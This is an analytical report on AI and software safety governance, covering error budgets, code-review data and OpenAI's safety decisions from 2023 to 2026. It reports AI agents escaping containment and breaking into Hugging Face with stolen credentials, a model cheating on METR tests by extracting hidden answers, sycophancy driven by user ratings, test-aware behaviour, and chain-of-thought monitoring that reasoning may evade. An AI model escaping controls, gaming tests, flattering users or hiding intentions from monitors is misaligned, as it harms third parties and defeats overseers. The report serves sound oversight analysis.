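After day 12, the developers can see that one more bad release might delay one of their launches, so they have their own reason to test more or slow down. The reliability engineers don't have to persuade them, and no one has to prove that the next release is dangerous, as engineers had to before Challenger's last flight. The monitoring system counts the failures, and both sides accepted the consequence before they knew whose launch it would delay. If they still disagree about the calculation, under Thurgood's policy they take the question to the chief technology officer.

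Google's engineers mention several weak points in the rule. It works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A team that keeps running out of budget may also loosen the target, which can be sensible when users wouldn't notice the difference but also makes it easy for the standard to slip. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests milder steps, such as an explicit agreement to spend more of each work cycle on reliability. These accounts come from the company that developed the method, and they don't compare services that used it with similar services that didn't.

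### Why error budgets are hard to copy for rare or severe harms

An error budget relies on failures that happen often enough to count. Suppose a company would accept one serious data theft every ten years. A service that meets this standard has a 99% chance of going 30 days without a theft, and one that is ten times as dangerous still has a 92% chance. A month without a theft is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of service the company has, and the first failure it counts may be the disaster it wanted to prevent.

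The budget also counts all failures the same way, which Google recognizes is sometimes wrong. *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts program that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Engineers can fix the first problem while the service keeps running. For the second, Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service, however much of the budget remains.

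These problems are worse for dangerous AI capabilities. A company and its customers can agree to tolerate 43 minutes of downtime, but it would be hard to defend an agreement to tolerate some amount of help with biological weapons. The victims would have had no part in the agreement, and users would still have the information the model had given them after the company withdrew it.

A company could instead count warning signs, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how many days serious findings stay unresolved, and stop releases once the count passed a limit. This would keep the main advantage of an error budget, that people agree on the consequence in advance. However, the warning signs would have to predict the harm, and staff would have a reason to want less testing if findings could stop their launch. The people counting would therefore need to be independent of the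 product team. An ordinary error budget doesn't need this independence because software counts the failures, and users can notice them too.

### Evidence on adoption and results

The longest record of how companies adopted these practices is *Infiltrating Security into Development*, a peer-reviewed analysis of earlier BSIMM data by Weir, Migues and colleagues. It covers 322 assessments of 211 companies from 2008 to 2020. Each assessment took about a month of a consultant's time and roughly 20 interviews, which makes it more reliable than a questionnaire that a company fills in itself. Weir and colleagues found little consistent growth in developers' security practices until 2015. In the next five years, the use of practices that prevent flaws roughly doubled, the use of those that detect flaws grew by about 30%, and security specialists did less policing of developers.

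All the companies had set up a security group, and 79% were based in the Americas. Two of the four researchers had helped collect the data. Different companies took part each year, so some of the growth may reflect which companies joined. Only 70 companies had more than one assessment. Among these, mandatory code review for every project was one of the five practices most often adopted and one of the five most often dropped. Weir and colleagues interpret the dropped practices as a sign that developers were taking over responsibility for security. Some companies may also have found that reviewing every change took too long.

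The evidence that companies have adopted DevSecOps is much better than the evidence that it prevents attacks. BSIMM doesn't measure breaches, and adopting more practices does not prove that a company's software has fewer flaws. DORA's surveys cover results, but mainly the speed and stability of releases. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a systematic review, collects problems and proposed remedies from peer-reviewed studies because companies widely report that adopting DevSecOps is difficult.

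Outsiders also can't use this research to check a particular company. BSIMM anonymizes the results it publishes. Weir and colleagues could not release even anonymized data, because readers might have identified the companies.

### Whether human review keeps pace with AI-written code

AI tools now let developers write changes faster than colleagues can read them. Encore's *The State of AI-Native Software Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, DORA linked a 25% increase in AI use to a 1.5% fall in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that by then AI increased the amount delivered, though often still at the cost of stability.

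*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized maker of business software through this change. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

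The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were still doing more review than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, so the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

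Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. However, He and colleagues caution that their measures don't capture security incidents or slower damage. Developers don't reverse a change for a security flaw until somebody finds the flaw, and the login flaw that Andrew Harris reported at Microsoft caused no visible trouble for years.

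The missing reviews may not have been worth much. Humans approved about half of the pull requests without comment, both before and after the change. An automated reviewer that examines every line could easily catch more than a colleague who glances at a change and approves it. But a tool that writes code and a tool that reviews it may miss the same errors, particularly if they use the same model. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

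Public code from AI developers shows a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this rate held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a small number of very productive people caused it.

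Human review was much rarer for "fleet operators", the study's term for contributors whose work shows signs of heavy automation. Their review rate fell below 30%, but they were already getting less review than others in early 2024, when their rate was about 50% and the researchers could not yet detect any AI use. The study covers only public code, and companies may treat the private code for their most capable models differently.

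Vendor surveys describe the same bottleneck. In a March 2026 Black Duck survey, 52% of respondents named manual review as a significant bottleneck with AI-written code, and 51% named security testing. In Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development*, 20% reported a serious incident linked to AI-written code and 49% reported a minor one. Both companies sell code-checking tools, and respondents may not always know whether AI wrote the code behind an incident.

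The company studied by He and colleagues had a target only for merged pull requests, so managers could meet it without noticing how much less of the code people were reading. The researchers recommend setting review targets as well, and deciding in advance which changes may ship without a human reading them. Some companies are moving in this direction. CIO Influence's *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 Revealing AI and Regulatory Compliance Reshaping Application Security* reports a 12% increase in the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-written code is safe to deploy. An AI company could apply the logic of an error budget to such a ranking by requiring human review of any change to a model's safeguards or to the systems that protect its weights, and stopping feature releases whenever the backlog of those reviews exceeded an agreed limit.

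## OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. After it released ChatGPT in late 2022, it became a consumer business and hired thousands of people, many from large technology companies. In early 2023, it began tracking ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues saw no reason to care about usage. During the same period, OpenAI promised computing power for long-term safety research, wrote rules for testing its most capable models, and had experienced staff try out each ChatGPT update before release.

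### What the 20% promise covered

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a cofounder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to the problem over that period.

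OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years for aligning superintelligence. The amount would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips, and the company did not say how much it would provide each year. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the work, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of the compute.

One person familiar with the team's work said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips when it made the promise, the team would get 200 chips a year, 50 chips a year, or 10 to 20 chips a year until the final year. If OpenAI later had 4,000 chips, even the most generous version would be 5% of its total.

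### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its chips through the company's regular budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that percentage has the same base as the promise, it is consistent with the promise only if most of the compute was due in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

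Kahn's anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, though research teams usually want more chips than they get. Executives who also had to supply chips for products could change the team's budget every three months, so its resources were never strictly reserved. NASA's safety offices had been in much the same position when the shuttle program decided how much safety work to buy from them.

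The team depended heavily on the standing in the company of Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November 2023, he and other directors voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said it became harder for the team to get compute after that. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning, which would mean the promise was already weak while Sutskever was on the board. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of compute delayed its more ambitious ideas.

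Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and had reached a "breaking point" (Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, another cofounder.

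Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work about future ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers spread among other teams see new models earlier, and Rasmussen would probably have preferred that arrangement to a separate department. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this case seriously but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. The Superalignment team worked on systems that did not exist yet, so no product manager needed its results to launch anything. After its members joined other groups, it also became much harder to find out how much compute their work received.

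Departing employees had a financial reason not to discuss any of this. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back equity that former employees had already earned if they criticized the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that the company was changing its paperwork. He also said OpenAI had never enforced it, but the clause could still have kept people quiet.

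### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. The launch was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, under which staff check models for dangerous capabilities before release. Staff had one week to do these checks. OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date, and employees received invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal republished.

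A member of the team that ran the tests disagreed, though he accepted that the schedule had been "squeezed." He told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had practiced beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he had also agreed with Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because executives find it easier to accept a bad result when they can still launch something.

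The fallback plan could help only if the evaluators had time to finish the tests and understand the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, that it would have little time to analyze them. According to a later account that Beebom summarized, researchers had nine days, worked 20-hour days and could not double-check their findings. Altman wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, and OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before it. Later work found that the model exceeded OpenAI's standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds, and researchers worked on a fix after release. OpenAI maintained that the model was safe enough to deploy.

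Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that usage rules could deal with it better. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI was not excused from acting just because society needed to respond. The change may have been unrelated to the finding about GPT-4o, but the framework would no longer require a check for the same problem.

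### Days instead of six months

After the GPT-4o launch, a spokesperson said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some evaluators had only days to test new models, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months before its 2023 release. One person testing o3, OpenAI's next model, called the shorter testing time "reckless," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

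OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI argued that it needed faster tests because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it would run automated tests on every model the framework covered and use slower expert studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

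This is similar to the argument for DevSecOps, and it is partly convincing. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a company that already has a set of tests can reuse them. The difference in thoroughness between six months of testing for GPT-4 and one week for a later model may therefore be smaller than the difference in time suggests. But automated tests work best for dangers people already know how to measure.

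The Financial Times also raised a problem with how OpenAI tests for hidden abilities. OpenAI had said it would look for them by fine-tuning its models, that is, training them further on specialized material such as biology data. An attacker might do the same, which could make a model dangerous even if it seemed harmless in ordinary tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had run these fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for the newer o3-mini cited a fine-tuning result from GPT-4o instead.

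OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Under the new framework, tests should reflect the access an attacker would have, and the framework gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. This rule is defensible for a model that customers can use but not retrain, but it is narrower than a general commitment to fine-tune and test each new model.

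Evaluators sometimes tested a "checkpoint," an unfinished version of a model, rather than the version OpenAI released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Outsiders could check OpenAI's claim by running the same tests on both versions, but they would need access to the checkpoint.

### How a flattering version of ChatGPT passed review

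On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT praised poor ideas, telling one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also encouraged users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

The fault came from training. OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes those that score well on several signals more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

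The update went through several checks before launch.

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of quality | Ability in math, coding and conversation | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Favorable |
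| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model behaved well in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported that the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Those staff set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. But people in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, and return visits had become an important measure of success.

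Despite its testers' concerns, OpenAI released an update that had shown good results, and later called this "the wrong call." Much like the engineers before Challenger's last flight, the testers had a worry but no numbers to support it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also fits, since the company could count return visits but had no measure of flattery.

A company can't reasonably cancel every update that gives a tester a bad feeling, and it is unclear how often such feelings had been wrong before. But OpenAI could have delayed this update until it had built a test for flattery, since it was not responding to an emergency and expected the change to be fairly subtle.

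A small trial also provides very little evidence about rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include seven such people. Even if a new version made all seven much worse, the average rating would hardly change.

### The rollback and OpenAI's new rules

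By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the update was going badly. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day, much less time than recalling a physical product. Public complaints had prompted OpenAI to act within two days.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced. Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too flattering, and this was one of them. An earlier version would have lacked improvements in math, science and coding, so OpenAI kept this one as the default for hundreds of millions of people.

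Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The April 25 version was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. A list of cases also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes. These rules dealt directly with what had gone wrong, but OpenAI did not name anyone who could block a launch over the product team's objections,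 so testers may still have had to persuade the same managers.

The next default model, GPT-5, was less flattering. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Many users found it cold. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a set of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The new rule about blocking launches still applied, but the company had again set a numerical target that a more flattering model could help it reach.

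### The board's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Altman. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Altman left, and OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had reviewed the o1 model's safety tests before the model came out.

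The September announcement does not make entirely clear whether the committee can delay a release alone or only with the rest of the board. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays" until the company put certain safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. If the committee can only request delays, its power depends on the directors' willingness to overrule the chief executive.

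No public record shows the committee delaying a release during this period. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, as O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported. It may have won changes in private. A company that expects a committee to object may also fix a problem before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell either of these apart from a committee that approves everything. (The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 concerned models still in development.)

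The committee also depends on company executives for much of its information. They brief it on tests of major releases, so it may never have discussed the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI had considered too minor to announce in advance. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticized OpenAI, said he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff.

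The committee gained some outside support in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the change, obtained formal commitments that safety decisions would come before financial considerations. Under the agreement with California, Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He is not on the company's own board but may attend its meetings as an observer. State officials now had a reason to ask about the committee's work, though its proceedings remained confidential.

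OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has less power than the board committee. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make a decision without consulting them. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster," whereas Microsoft's security advisors could hold up a product.

### The clause about competitors

The April 2025 framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may reduce the required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than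 the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

One argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere, but still have drawbacks. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses may also turn away researchers working on vaccines, and strict safeguards could drive customers to a less careful company's product. Another argument is that writing the conditions down in advance is better than quietly ignoring the framework when a rival gets ahead.

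The strength of this argument depends largely on which model people with bad intentions would use. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and those on a rival's equally capable model stop 80. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to stop only 85 and they would still be stronger than the rival's. If everyone making such attempts would use the rival's model anyway, the change does little harm. If they use whichever chatbot they already have, 15 of every 100 attempts on OpenAI's model would succeed instead of one. The condition about overall risk should then prevent the change, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself, when it has a commercial reason to reach a low estimate.

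The clause could also weaken safeguards across the industry. If several companies had the same rule, one company's careless release would let the others lower their standards to just above that company's, and a still more careless release would let them lower them again. Vaughan described NASA's standards falling in similar small steps. The requirement to announce any change makes such a decline easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic has also had to decide how far its own commitments should depend on what its rivals do.

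OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already present from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. None of the clause's special conditions apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with any redactions it considers necessary.

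## OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI stopped training some of its most capable models twice in 2026, in August and from September 20 to October 1. Each time, a model had recently reached computers or networks it was supposed to stay out of. Over the same months, four senior people in safety and ethics left, the company fired three safety researchers, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that tested for catastrophic risks.

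### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than usual so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

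A release gate could not have prevented the break-in at another company, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. In 2025, OpenAI restored an older version of ChatGPT within a day, but it couldn't undo the break-in.

There had been some warning in June, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautioned that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating on a test is much less serious than breaking into a company, but both involve a model exploiting a weakness in its surroundings instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI later brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report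 in late August.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

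OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree, mainly about whether those people still form a team.

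The answer matters less than who controls their pay, budget and time. If Jain does, the change may have done little harm. If the managers who build the models do, the change would resemble Microsoft's 2014 reorganization, which put the people who ran the SDL inside the division that sold cloud services. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this. There is some evidence in the company's favor. About a week after the reported shutdown, staff applying the Preparedness Framework raised an alarm that delayed a major model.

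By August 18, four senior people had left OpenAI: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* gives no reasons for the departures. They may have left for different reasons, but OpenAI lost much of its senior safety experience just as it was rewriting its rules.

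### The August pause

One of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down in August was the Hugging Face incident. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately which projects could resume.

The other reason was Astra, a model then in development, which had not taken part in the Hugging Face incident. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The next day, OpenAI said in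 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff trained at a smaller scale and looked for evidence that the safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and tests already met the new requirements, but a significant number of projects had to wait. Safety and alignment projects were among the first to move to the more secure systems.

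OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders make such decisions. Sam Altman defended the pause, saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. He also told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as their developers intended. The pause looks more like a decision by top executives than a veto by safety staff, although the staff's test results prompted it.

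OpenAI said the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but published no total in money or time. Automated monitors now had to watch reinforcement learning and tests in which a model could use tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they had to watch every use of tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitors needed about 20% as much computing power as running the models they watched, though this varied considerably between projects. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

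The monitoring is better protected than the computing power OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, because the rule ties monitoring to work the company wants to do. Researchers who want to train a more powerful model with tools must also pay for monitors, and the bill grows with the amount of training. Managers could still save money by narrowing the rule or using weaker monitors.

Under the monitoring rules, doubt also counted in favor of stopping, which reversed the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers had faced. OpenAI's monitors had to raise an alert within about 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, a group that included research staff, who might want their run to continue, had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

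The monitors rely partly on a model's "chain of thought," the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

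Some of the August slowdown would have been hard to avoid, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company and its test systems needed to be secured. Saying that a model may be too dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. But securing the test systems did not obviously require OpenAI to keep its largest training run on hold. OpenAI accepted that delay even though Anthropic, its main rival, had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading AI company delaying a model specifically because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

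Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and said companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable standards. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom also considered it a legitimate effort and argued that, without it, more researchers would have left. If that is right, employees' ability to resign may have influenced OpenAI's leaders more than any formal power employees had. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

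### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Twenty-five days earlier, it had announced that it could not rule out the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says that the company restarted the large training run on August 28 while continuing to hold back some smaller experiments.

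Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, staff built another test from 20 more recent ones. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened web browser.

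The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI relied on separate filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts to catch more of them. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

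The second result is less reassuring because models don't always behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. OpenAI also built this test after learning how the July incident happened, so the result is weaker evidence about escape methods that nobody has seen yet.

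OpenAI planned to release Astra in stages. A small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems. Other customers would get a more restricted model. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks that had nothing to do with security. On September 1, OpenAI said only that the model would be available soon. A version called GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by November 17, when the research group Epoch AI published tests of it.

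Safety work clearly changed the timing of this release and what customers could do with the model. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so the company did not need an exception. But OpenAI also decided what counted as sufficient, and it was already rewriting the framework.

### The pause from September 20 to October 1

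OpenAI stopped work again on September 20, just over three weeks after restarting its large training run, and this time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. The company resumed training and evaluation on October 1.

| | August | September 20 to October 1 |
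|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking | A research model gained limited internet access |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for about two weeks, and the largest planned run until August 28 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What continued | Projects that met the new security rules, with smaller-scale training under stricter controls | Work on less capable models |
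| Cost | "Great cost and delays" to research, plus the new monitoring | A loss of ground to competitors, by OpenAI's account |

OpenAI presents this pause, like the one in August, as its own decision. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later signed a post saying it hurt OpenAI's ability to compete, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Stopping evaluation also hurts safety, because staff learn about a model's dangers by testing it. The pause was still a reasonable precaution, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped during a test.

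The new security rules in August included controls to keep risky work away from the internet. Those controls evidently had a gap or did not yet cover every project, so OpenAI may have restarted too early. But it stopped its most important work over limited internet access, which is much less serious than the break-in in July. That suggests it had become quicker to stop, as a company should if it wants to avoid the normalization of deviance.

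After the second pause, OpenAI ran its most advanced training without live internet access and had its strongest models test the barriers continually. A central system can now cut off output from a project's models within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff have a separate 30 minutes to judge an alert, so the system helps only after someone has decided to stop.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

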